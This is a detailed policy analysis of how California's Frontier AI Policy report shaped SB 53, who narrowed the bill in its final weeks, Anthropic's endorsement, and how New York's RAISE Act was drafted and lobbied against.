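Newsom announced the panel on 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047. His office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) names its three leaders: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They were asked to develop "workable guardrails" from evidence about where frontier models and their risks were heading. Li had opposed SB 1047, so the bill's supporters had reason to expect unwelcome advice.

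Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie led the writing, and the other contributors came from the same three institutions. The draft's 24 reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both signed the professors' letter for SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists no author or reviewer as affiliated with an AI company, although Anthropic (2025) described the panel as academics and industry experts when it endorsed SB 53. Developers' documented role was to comment on the draft.

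The panel published that draft on 18 March 2025. It collected comments through an online form with five questions, according to AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The panel received more than 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, so none sent more than half. The panel summarised the comments without naming the commenters, so outsiders can't trace a change in the final report to a particular developer.

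In its published response, Anthropic welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency and said it already did many of the things the draft recommended. It also noted that no law required a frontier developer to have a safety policy, even one whose contents it chose itself, and thought the government could change this with a light touch. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, commented on liability and insurance. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025), some safety advocates backed the draft's proposals, including outside assessment of models, while other critics of the industry wanted tougher compliance rules.

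The final report came out on 17 June 2025. In response to comments, the panel strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power and discussed whistleblower protection for people who are not employees. It also added evidence of risk from worrying test results that several developers had published since the draft. OpenAI had written in April that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The draft had compared AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, which hid what they knew about the harm they caused. Some commenters objected that AI companies were already publishing safety reports. The panel kept the comparisons but wrote that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

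### What it recommended

The panel took no position on any bill. Its approach was to "trust but verify", since developers know the most about their models but others should be able to check their claims. It relied on a Stanford index that scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed in 2024. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for what developers did to reduce them, and 15 percent for the effects of their models once in use. The panel wanted developers to disclose more about their safety practices, security, testing before release, and sources of training data.

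The panel mainly had independent researchers in mind for third-party assessment. Thousands of people are willing to test models, and they have more varied backgrounds than a company's own staff and no financial ties to the company. But companies' terms of service often prohibit such research, so the panel suggested a "safe harbor" that would protect researchers acting in good faith from bans and lawsuits.

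The panel identified a gap in existing whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal acts. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may be taking a serious risk without breaking any law. The panel suggested that legislators consider protecting employees who report such risks in good faith. It left open whether to protect contractors too, since this would increase accountability but also companies' costs.

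The panel also proposed a system for reporting AI incidents, similar to those for aircraft and vaccines. Developers would have to report incidents, and users could choose to. The panel recommended defining incidents narrowly at first, so that minor reports would not bury the important ones.

The panel's advice on thresholds was mostly about what to avoid. A test based on company size could miss a small developer with a powerful model, such as China's DeepSeek, and catch a large company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Computing power is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training, but it is a poor guide to risk. The panel thought it might work best as a first filter to select companies for closer scrutiny, and wanted officials to be able to change both the cutoff and the measure used.

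None of the panel's eight principles calls for liability, a new regulator or a ban on releasing dangerous models.

### From the report to the bill

In the spring of 2025, SB 53 still contained only the whistleblower rules and CalCompute, and it covered developers that had used at least $100 million of computing power to train a model. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) had received no timely opposition when it considered the bill in April. In May, the Senate voted unanimously for a bill that did not yet require safety frameworks or incident reports.

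According to Bloomberg Law, Wiener had wanted to shape the bill around the panel's work since the panel's draft report in March. He added the new duties on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. In the sponsors' announcement, Encode AI (2025) presented these duties both as the panel's recommendations and as promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) took up the bill on 16 July with further amendments, which Wiener had agreed to.

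| Subject | The panel's advice | SB 53 on 8 July | Committee amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose risks, safeguards, security and test results | Published safety framework, and a report with each new model | Publish the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, and the reasoning behind test results |
| Third-party assessment | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Disclose whether and how outsiders tested the model | Yearly audits from 2030 |
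| Whistleblowers | Consider covering serious risks that break no law | Protection for employees and contractors who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the bill | No major change |
| Incident reports | Required from developers, optional for users | 15-day deadline for developers; the public may also report | 24 hours if lives are in danger; yearly public summary |
| Thresholds | Avoid company size and do not rely on computing power alone | 10^26 operations; the attorney general may revise the definition | Annual revenue above $100 million as well |

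The bill's wording is close to the panel's in several places. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers had, whether they were independent, and whether the developer limited what they could disclose. The July bill required developers to publish all of this. The panel also suggested judging a threshold by how early a company can tell that it is covered, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The bill required the attorney general to consider the same points when revising the definition of a large developer.

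The bill follows the panel's wording most closely in its findings, the opening statements in which legislators explain why they are acting. Five of the panel's eight principles appear there with few changes, though findings impose no obligations. The panel had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as the main ways to increase transparency, but the July findings left out third-party evaluations. The committee did not restore the phrase, even though it was adding audits to the bill.

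The bill also omitted the panel's proposed safe harbor for researchers and its ideas on disclosing where training data came from, though a 2024 California law already covered part of that disclosure.

### What the committee added

The committee's staff justified most of their amendments with passages from the panel's report, but often went beyond its advice. As evidence that the risks were growing, Bommasani and colleagues had quoted warnings from Google and OpenAI that their models were approaching the companies' own danger thresholds. The staff took the warnings to show that thresholds were central to how companies managed risk, yet the bill did not require companies to publish them. Under the amendments, a developer would have to state its thresholds, say what it would do when a model reached one, and report to the attorney general the first time this happened.

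The audit requirement is harder to attribute to the panel. The panel had argued for independent checks and mentioned auditing, but it valued outside evaluators because they had no contracts with developers. Under the committee's version, each developer would hire its own auditor. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its safety framework and whether the framework was clear enough to judge compliance, which is a different job from that of a researcher testing a model for dangerous abilities. The staff also had another precedent in New York's RAISE Act, which the state's legislature had just passed with an audit requirement. In their letter to the committee, the sponsors listed four recommendations that SB 53 carried out, and audits were not among them.

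The panel did influence the starting date for audits. People commenting on its draft had warned that AI auditing was an immature field without agreed standards, and the staff cited these comments when they delayed the requirement until 2030. The staff hoped a future legal duty would encourage auditors to enter the market. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, legislators removed the audits before the bill passed and made developers' assessments of risks from internal use confidential.

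The staff followed only part of the panel's advice on thresholds. They quoted its doubts about computing power, then added a revenue test, although the panel had cautioned against general measures of company size. The test's $100 million threshold came from a proposal Anthropic had published on 7 July, nine days before the hearing. The staff wanted to exempt start-ups, and the panel had accepted that a revenue test might suit that purpose. But the computing and revenue tests together would still miss a small company with a dangerous model, a case the panel had worried about.

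The committee also filled in the penalties, which the 8 July version had left blank and for which the panel had proposed no amounts. A harmless, unknowing violation would cost up to $10,000, and a developer could avoid its first such fine by correcting the problem within 30 days. A knowing violation that created a risk of death or catastrophe would cost up to $1 million the first time and $10 million after that. The amended bill also lowered the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50. The staff gave no reason for lowering it, and described the amendments they had not discussed individually as clarifying, technical and cleanup changes.

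### Bengio's report and the "evidence dilemma"

Another academic work, the International AI Safety Report, shaped the committee's case for acting. Published in January 2025, it reviewed research on what general-purpose AI could do and what risks it posed. Bengio chaired it, 96 experts contributed, and 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The report described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, while those that wait for proof may be too late to prevent harm.

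The committee's staff quoted this passage on the first page of their analysis and organised their discussion by the report's categories of risk. They also wrote that Newsom's veto had stressed the need to address the evidence dilemma. Newsom had asked for regulation based on evidence but had not used the term "evidence dilemma". The staff's description made SB 53 look like an answer to the veto, because requiring companies to disclose test results and incidents produces some of the evidence he wanted.

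The California panel had based its account of the risks on Bengio's report, so when the staff cited both, they were partly citing the same evidence twice. Bengio had also reviewed the panel's draft, and he praised SB 53 in the sponsors' July announcement. These endorsements are therefore not independent, though that doesn't make the evidence wrong.

Bommasani and colleagues, summarising the international report, called the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control "unclear but growing". They added that some experts thought such dangers were decades away and others thought they could arrive within months. SB 53's findings leave out some of this uncertainty, mentioning only "growing evidence".

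### Evidence and wording

Academics can give a legislature facts and arguments that justify a rule, or they can supply the rule's wording. Evidence can persuade a legislator to require incident reports, but someone still has to decide what counts as an incident, who receives the report and how soon. The panel left most of these choices open. The people who drafted and amended the bill set the 15-day deadline, the attorney general's role and the size of the fines.

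The European Union gave academics more control over wording than California did. Its AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. The European Commission appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to chair the groups that drafted the code, and Bengio chaired a group on reducing the most serious risks. Developers commented on the drafts and attended workshops with the chairs, but the chairs were responsible for the text. In California, Bengio supplied evidence and public support instead of helping to write the rules.

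Senator Scott Wiener's office noted in a September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that the EU's law requires developers to send their safety plans privately to a government agency. SB 53 requires less detail but makes the plans public. This matches the panel's view that journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to notice harm.

### A mandate or a milder bill?

The panel may have given the sponsors' ideas the governor's authority. SB 1047 had already included published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and audits. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* described the panel's principles as surprisingly similar to the final version of the vetoed bill. The same ideas were harder for Newsom to dismiss when they came from a panel that he had chosen and that Li helped lead.

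Alternatively, the panel may have replaced the sponsors' programme with a milder one. SB 53 had no duty to take reasonable care, no ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, no required shutdown capability and no checks on cloud customers. A developer could meet its main duties by publishing a weak safety framework and following it.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a better explanation than the panel's work for why SB 53 lacked the earlier bill's strictest parts. Wiener had already left them out when he introduced SB 53 in January 2025, two months before the panel published anything. He strengthened the bill after the panel reported. He might have expanded it anyway, but the report gave him a reason from Newsom's own advisers.

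In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), Newsom thanked the panel and used its work to argue against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but did not mention SB 53. He never promised to sign a bill based on the panel's report.

The bill's opponents also treated the report as an authority. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told the committee that the bill departed from the panel's findings. They cited the panel's doubts about computing thresholds, its warning to be careful about disclosing specific vulnerabilities, and its advice to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. The staff replied that the bill did concentrate on marginal risk, because it covered only four dangerous capabilities. The Chamber had a point about one of them, assisting in a cyberattack, since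 ordinary software can do that too. Relying on the panel gave the sponsors a strong argument for the duties it recommended, but it also gave the Chamber a way to object to any duty that went further.

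## Who narrowed SB 53 in its last weeks?

SB 53 was at its strictest in July 2025, after the Assembly's privacy committee had amended it. By 5 September legislators had removed the audits, narrowed the whistleblower protection and made several other cuts. Wiener's office says that the governor's office, companies, advocates and academics took part in the talks, but it has not said who asked for which changes. Trade groups had requested many of the September changes in writing, though not the higher revenue threshold. The governor's office probably had the most power over the text, since Newsom could veto the bill.

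### Two rounds of cuts

The Assembly Appropriations Committee made the first round of changes at its suspense hearing on 29 August. Its chair, Buffy Wicks, announced that the committee was passing the bill without the audits and with a revenue threshold of $500 million instead of $100 million, according to a CalMatters transcript. The other changes followed on the Assembly floor, most of them on 5 September. The table compares the text in the privacy committee's July analysis with the text in its September analysis.

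| Subject | Committee version, July | 5 September version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $1 million by type of violation; $10 million for repeating the worst type | $1 million for any violation |
| Who counts as a whistleblower | Employees, and contractors, advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
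| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Summaries sent confidentially to the state |
| Who can change the definition of a large developer | The attorney general | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than 50 |

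Without audits, nobody outside a company will routinely check whether it follows its own safety framework. The attorney general can still seek a fine if it doesn't, but would have to learn of the problem from an employee, an incident report or a careful reader of the company's publications. Under the July version, an auditor would have examined the company's internal records every year and sent the attorney general a short summary.

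The higher revenue threshold helps medium-sized developers. Under the July version, a company with a frontier model and revenue of $300 million would have had to publish a safety framework. It now has to publish only basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. But the September version also extended these lighter duties, along with incident reporting, to frontier developers with revenue below $100 million, which the July version had left out. The largest companies did not benefit from the higher threshold. The San Francisco Public Press named five that exceed both the revenue and computing thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

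The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million affected only repeated violations of the worst kind, since the maximum for a first one was already $1 million. For minor violations the maximum rose, because the September version dropped the $10,000 limit for harmless mistakes and the 30-day grace period, although the fine still depends on how serious the violation is.

The $1 million fine is for breaking the law's rules on planning and disclosure, not for causing deaths, and one disaster could involve several violations. The Public Press's figure of $20,000 per life, which divides the fine by 50 casualties, is therefore misleading. Still, the fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, so bad publicity will probably worry these companies more.

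### Fewer whistleblowers and fewer reports

The whistleblower changes affected ordinary employees as well as contractors. The July version of the bill protected an engineer on a product team who reported a catastrophic risk, but the September version does so only if the engineer's job includes responsibility for safety incidents. The committee's staff noted that outside testers and auditors had also lost their protection. Older California law still protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, including SB 53, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

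According to the San Francisco Public Press, contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors. The newspaper appears to have misread SB 53 when it reported that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" do require harm, but the law uses that term to define which employees it covers. Those employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, and they need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The bar is still high, because the danger must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

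The change on stolen weights may be the most serious. If foreign hackers copied a company's most powerful model, the company would not have to tell the state until someone was hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called such a theft "a huge, huge red flag". An early report would give officials time to prepare for an attack instead of only investigating it afterward. In July the committee had also added a duty to report the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds, but the September version dropped it.

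A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and the committee's staff wrote that the most serious risks might emerge during this period. The July version required the developer to publish its assessments of these risks on a schedule it chose. The developer now sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. Officials may therefore learn as much as they would have under the July version, but journalists and independent researchers will learn less.

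The September version removed the attorney general's power to redefine a large developer, which makes the law slower to adapt. As training becomes more efficient, models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may become dangerous, and only a new law can extend coverage to them. The September version also stopped cities and counties from adopting their own rules for frontier models.

The casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 in July, not in September as the Public Press reports. The change probably came from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, who told Wiener at a committee hearing that a hundred "seems like a lot". Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, said of the choice of threshold, "We had to pick a number." The lower figure strengthened the bill, because developers have to plan for smaller disasters.

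### Who asked for the changes?

The privacy committee's staff wrote that the narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns", but did not say whose concerns led to which change. The most detailed requests are in a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, which the committee quoted at length. They asked Wiener to:

- take away the attorney general's power to redefine a large developer;
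- merge the overlapping definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "dangerous capability";
- exclude harms that rely on publicly available information;
- stop requiring companies to describe their safety measures "in specific detail";
- accept the model cards that companies already publish as transparency reports;
- punish false statements only if they were intentional or reckless.

The September version made the first five changes and part of the sixth, exempting a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable at the time. This many matches in one revision are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the trade groups, or others who wanted the same changes, probably influenced it.

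Other changes fit the letter less well. The groups' first complaint was that SB 53 regulated developers by size instead of models by risk. In their view, the $500 million threshold made this worse, and they objected to it in September. Anthropic had proposed a threshold of $100 million, and none of the letters the committee quoted asked for a higher one. Smaller developers or their investors had the clearest interest in raising it to $500 million, but there is no public evidence that they requested this.

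The trade groups objected to the bill's use of "employee" for people who were not employees, but the new term they suggested, "covered person", would still have included contractors. The September version instead introduced "covered employee", which excludes contractors and so went further than the groups had asked.

The July letter does not discuss audits, because the groups wrote it before the committee added them. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the stricter bill despite renewed industry objections. The audits were then dropped in the Appropriations Committee. Cost to the state is unlikely to be the reason, since developers would have hired the auditors and the audits would not have begun until 2030. According to CalMatters' transcript of the August hearing, Wicks described the changes to many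 bills, including several of Wiener's, as "author's amendments", but said only that SB 53 would pass "as amended". This suggests that the Appropriations Committee wanted the cuts more than Wiener did, though he may have agreed to them beforehand.

### The governor's office and the developers

Two people involved in the negotiations said publicly that Newsom's administration took part. Wiener described intensive work "with stakeholders including the administration" before the floor amendments, according to CalMatters' transcript of the 11 September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen, Encode's vice-president of public policy, said the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the administration and others over "good faith concerns about large developers". Both had a reason to mention the governor, because legislators are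 more willing to vote for a bill he seems likely to sign, but his staff could easily have contradicted them if they were wrong.

The July version of the bill required developers to send incident reports to the attorney general, whom Californians elect separately from the governor. The September version sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead and gave the yearly review of the law's definitions to the Department of Technology. Both agencies are part of the governor's administration. Newsom's staff may have wanted this arrangement, but money could also explain part of it. According to the Assembly's floor analysis, the attorney general's department had said that it could not carry out its duties under the bill without extra funding.

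Newsom also had the most leverage. This time Wiener heard from the administration before the text was final, and ignoring it would have been a big risk.

The developers' part is less clear. Mebust told the Public Press that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet. Technical assistance could mean explaining how companies count computing operations or supplying whole clauses. The Public Press also cited a July Politico report that Wiener had written to several AI companies asking for suggestions to improve the bill.

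OpenAI wrote to Newsom that the state should treat any company that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The final bill lets the Office of Emergency Services decide whether to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if it is at least as strict as SB 53. The July version had no such clause. The final bill has no equivalent for international frameworks.

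The September changes did not end the industry's opposition. At the hearing on 11 September, lobbyists for the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association were still asking for amendments. In their letter, they thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but objected to the quarterly reports on internal models, the lack of a grace period and the special whistleblower rules. They also wanted the bill to say that a developer was not responsible for a model after someone else had substantially modified it. The governor signed the amended bill.

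### What the records request produced

The San Francisco Public Press asked the legislature for records that might show who had influenced the bill. The Senate Rules Committee released only an archive of letters to other committees, from dozens of organisations and companies. In these letters, opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower protections. The committee released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption that allows but does not require the legislature to withhold such records.

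The newspaper had no more success with interviews. Wiener said on 17 September, four days after the bill passed, that he could not recall many details of the amendments because the end of the session had been so hectic. It then asked his office which organisations and people had been involved. A spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Three of his senior staff did not answer repeated emails asking who had made the changes and why.

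Late changes with no named source were not new in Sacramento. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has helped California lawmakers with AI bills, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that industry lobbyists could turn a well-meant bill into "something that is meaningless" at the last moment. He was speaking a year before the SB 53 amendments, so his remark describes a pattern and is not evidence about this bill. The letters alone cannot show who narrowed SB 53, though the emails and drafts that the Rules Committee withheld might.

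### Anthropic's 2024 requests, a year later

Anthropic had asked for several of SB 53's features in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. The table shows whether and when five of its requests entered SB 53.

| Anthropic's 2024 request | Committee version, July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days to report an incident | Yes, except when lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Let developers decide what their safety plan contains | Required topics in detail, but no set standards | Required topics in less detail, no set standards |
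| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No | Yes |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations | No | Yes, for all lawful federal activity |
| Make developers liable for a catastrophe if a poor safety plan contributed to it | No | No |

The 15-day deadline and the freedom over content therefore did not come out of the September talks. The other two changes did, but Anthropic was not alone in wanting them. The trade groups had also objected to the treatment of contractors, and their July letter listed "federation operation" (probably a slip for "federal operations") among the things to exclude from catastrophic risk.

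Under the federal exclusion, a developer's framework does not have to address deaths that the military lawfully causes with the developer's models. This has some practical importance because the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

SB 53 is quite different from what Anthropic proposed in 2024 because it has no liability rule. It lets companies write their own safety plans, as Anthropic wanted, but does not make them liable if a weak plan contributes to a disaster. Victims might still sue for negligence under existing law, but SB 53 does not require courts to consider the quality of the company's plan.

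In its 2025 letter of support, which the committee quoted, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It did not mention liability. The September negotiators did not remove the liability rule, which was already absent from the July version.

### The sponsors' defence and its critics

Encode defended the narrower whistleblower protection. Its vice-president Sunny Gandhi told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against the companies. He said Encode wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the developers' worries about trade secrets and about being drawn into disputes by whistleblowers.

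The worry about trade secrets is a weak argument for this cut, though it is reasonable in general. Even the July version protected only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company, not disclosures to the press, and it kept the reports to the attorney general out of public records. A contractor could have made false or trivial accusations, and the attorney general could have shared a report with other officials, who might have leaked it. But these risks seem small compared with the chance that an outside tester would be the first to notice a serious danger.

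Woodside, of the Secure AI Project, defended the bill as a whole. He called its transparency rules "evidence-generating policy" because nobody yet knows what harms AI will cause, and the disclosures can help legislators write better laws later. This is a good argument for passing SB 53 instead of nothing, but it does not justify the September cuts, several of which reduced the evidence the law will produce. Legislators will not get audit results or reports of weight thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, and the public will not see the assessments of models in internal use.

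Two early supporters regretted the whistleblower changes. Margaux Ewen directs the whistleblower programme at The Signals Network, a nonprofit that has represented whistleblowers in prominent technology cases. Ewen told the Public Press that the network found the narrower definition "concerning" because the industry was growing fast with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns for government transparency, had expected "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections. Rosenberg said that if SB 53 was the only AI safety law California ever passed, it was "nowhere near good enough".

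Both groups were still on the committee's list of supporters on 11 September, though the list may have been out of date. Neither was a sponsor, and they had supported the bill largely for the provisions that Wiener later cut. Encode and the Secure AI Project had worked for the whole bill, so they had more to lose if it failed. The sponsors may have been right that the governor would not sign a stronger version, but his staff's requests are secret, so nobody outside the talks can check.

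### Anthropic's endorsement and the final votes

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. LegiScan records no later changes, so the endorsement itself did not change the bill's wording. Anthropic may have won concessions earlier by hinting that it would support a narrower bill, but no such offer is public.

Anthropic had good reasons to support the final version. It wrote that the requirements would formalise practices it and many of its competitors already followed. Complying would therefore require little change, and the law would stop competitors from abandoning the same practices to save time or money. In its letter, it warned that without such a law, developers could face growing pressure to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes.

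Anthropic's endorsement probably changed few votes in the legislature. The stricter July version, with audits, had passed the privacy committee with no votes against. On 11 September the narrower version passed the same committee 12–1. At that hearing, Anthropic's lobbyist, Emily Pappas, spoke briefly in support. Later the vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position on the bill. Wiener said he could not speak for them and did not mention Anthropic, according to CalMatters. Dixon's question gave him a clear chance to cite the endorsement if he thought it would persuade sceptical members.

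The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29–8 the next day. SB 1047 had received 48 votes in the Assembly and 30 in the Senate. SB 53 was much milder, and the governor's staff had helped negotiate it. Those two facts explain the gain in the Assembly at least as well as Anthropic's support does.

Anthropic's endorsement may have mattered more to Newsom. In 2024 the company had told him only that SB 1047's benefits likely outweighed its costs. This time Anthropic, which the law would regulate, openly asked for the bill to pass, and that made it harder to argue that frontier developers could not operate under the rules. But Google took no public position, and Newsom's administration had helped shape the text before Anthropic endorsed it, so he might well have signed it without the endorsement.

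Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In his signing statement, he wrote that California was protecting its residents "while pressing the federal government to act on national standards". In November, Wiener told reporters that he had no plans to update the law.

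## Why did New York's RAISE Act end up close to California's law?

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53, one that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Six months later Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with SB 53's, and the legislators had ten days to negotiate to restore what they could of their bill. The resulting law copies most of California's duties but gives companies less time to report incidents and has a stronger regulator.

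### Drafting with the developers

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science and worked in industry for almost a decade, wrote the first draft in August 2024. He said in an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025) that he sent it to all the major developers and rewrote it in December after they returned edits. They sent more edits after he introduced the bill in March 2025. He also worked from the criticism of SB 1047. The early draft described in Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* kept SB 1047's safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protection, but left out its shutdown requirement, public computing cluster and new state board.

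In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said he proposed the bill because companies were not living up to the safety promises they had made to the White House in 2023. He said some groups had engaged with his drafts in depth, while venture capital groups in California had declined to send edits and then spent money to kill the bill.

The bill lost two of its main parts before it passed. The March text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a yearly outside audit and protected employees and contractors who reported serious risks. The June text, published under the same title, contains neither. The June text also made developers less responsible for other people's misuse of their models. It held them responsible only if the misuse was foreseeable and preventable, in addition to the March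 requirement that they had made the harm substantially easier to inflict.

The maximum fines also changed between March and June. They had been 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and 15 percent for later violations. They became $10 million and $30 million, which was a reduction for any developer that had spent more than $200 million. For a developer that had spent $2 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation would have fallen from $100 million to $10 million.

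Bores himself said that the industry refused to accept the audits, and that they were removed after he consulted companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Bellan, 2025, *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*). He had argued for audits in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, so he probably did not drop them by choice. But he was keen to show that he had listened to industry, and he did not say which company objected. It is not clear who wanted the whistleblower section removed.

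### The bill that passed

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Before releasing a model, they had to publish a safety plan and put safeguards in place against "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. They could not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The attorney general could seek fines or a court order before anyone had been hurt.

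Developers also had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Theft of a model's weights counted as one if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if the thief had not yet used the model.

Because the bill's main threshold was spending, it would have covered companies with powerful models but little revenue. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever's company. The bill also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The legislators meant this to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

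Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, replied that this "misses the mark", according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. He was right about ordinary start-ups, which spend far less than the bill's $100 million threshold on training. But a company with few staff and no sales could still have crossed it if it had rich investors.

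### Encode, Hinton and Bengio

Nonprofits played a less visible part than in California. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, listed itself, Encode, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters of the bill. Encode says it did "on-the-ground policy work" on both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but doesn't say what this involved in New York. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, now leads Encode's state policy work, so the group could draw on experience from both Californian bills. It is a plausible source of advice, but no public letter or draft shows that it wrote any of the text. The evidence of outside editing points mostly to the developers.

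Hinton and Bengio gave the bill scientific authority. Bores told Tech Brew that "two of the godfathers of AI" and many academics supported its details. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received were in favour, and some came from start-ups and venture capital firms. This support may have helped in the legislature, but it did not prevent the removal of the release ban in December.

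### The campaign against the bill

The legislature did not formally deliver the bill to Hochul until 9 December, according to Open States, so opponents had six months to lobby her. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked her to veto it. By October, the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in the state. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to contact officials and spread the group's message on social media.

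The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the act appeared more than six million times, and some of its Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his child safety bill two years earlier.

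Universities became involved through the AI Alliance, an association whose members include Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Dartmouth and Yale's engineering school are also members. The alliance had already lobbied against SB 1047. In June 2025 it wrote to New York legislators calling the RAISE Act "unworkable", and on 23 November it began advertising against the bill. It probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on the advertisements, which may have reached more than two million people.

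The advertisements warned that the act would slow down a technology sector with 400,000 jobs in New York. Most of those jobs were at companies the act would not have regulated, since very few companies had spent $100 million on training. The act also exempted academic research at accredited universities, so the universities were not protecting themselves from its rules. They may have worried that Meta and other companies would stop sharing models, but they did not say so. When Field asked the universities whether they knew about the campaign, only Northeastern replied, and it did not comment before publication.

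Academia was therefore on both sides of the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it in their own names, while the universities opposed it only through an association they belonged to, and some may not have known what the association was doing.

### Ten days in December

Hochul received the bill on 9 December and sent the legislators her proposed changes the same day. She had replaced the entire text with an almost word-for-word copy of SB 53. From then, she had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill, veto it or agree on amendments, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*.

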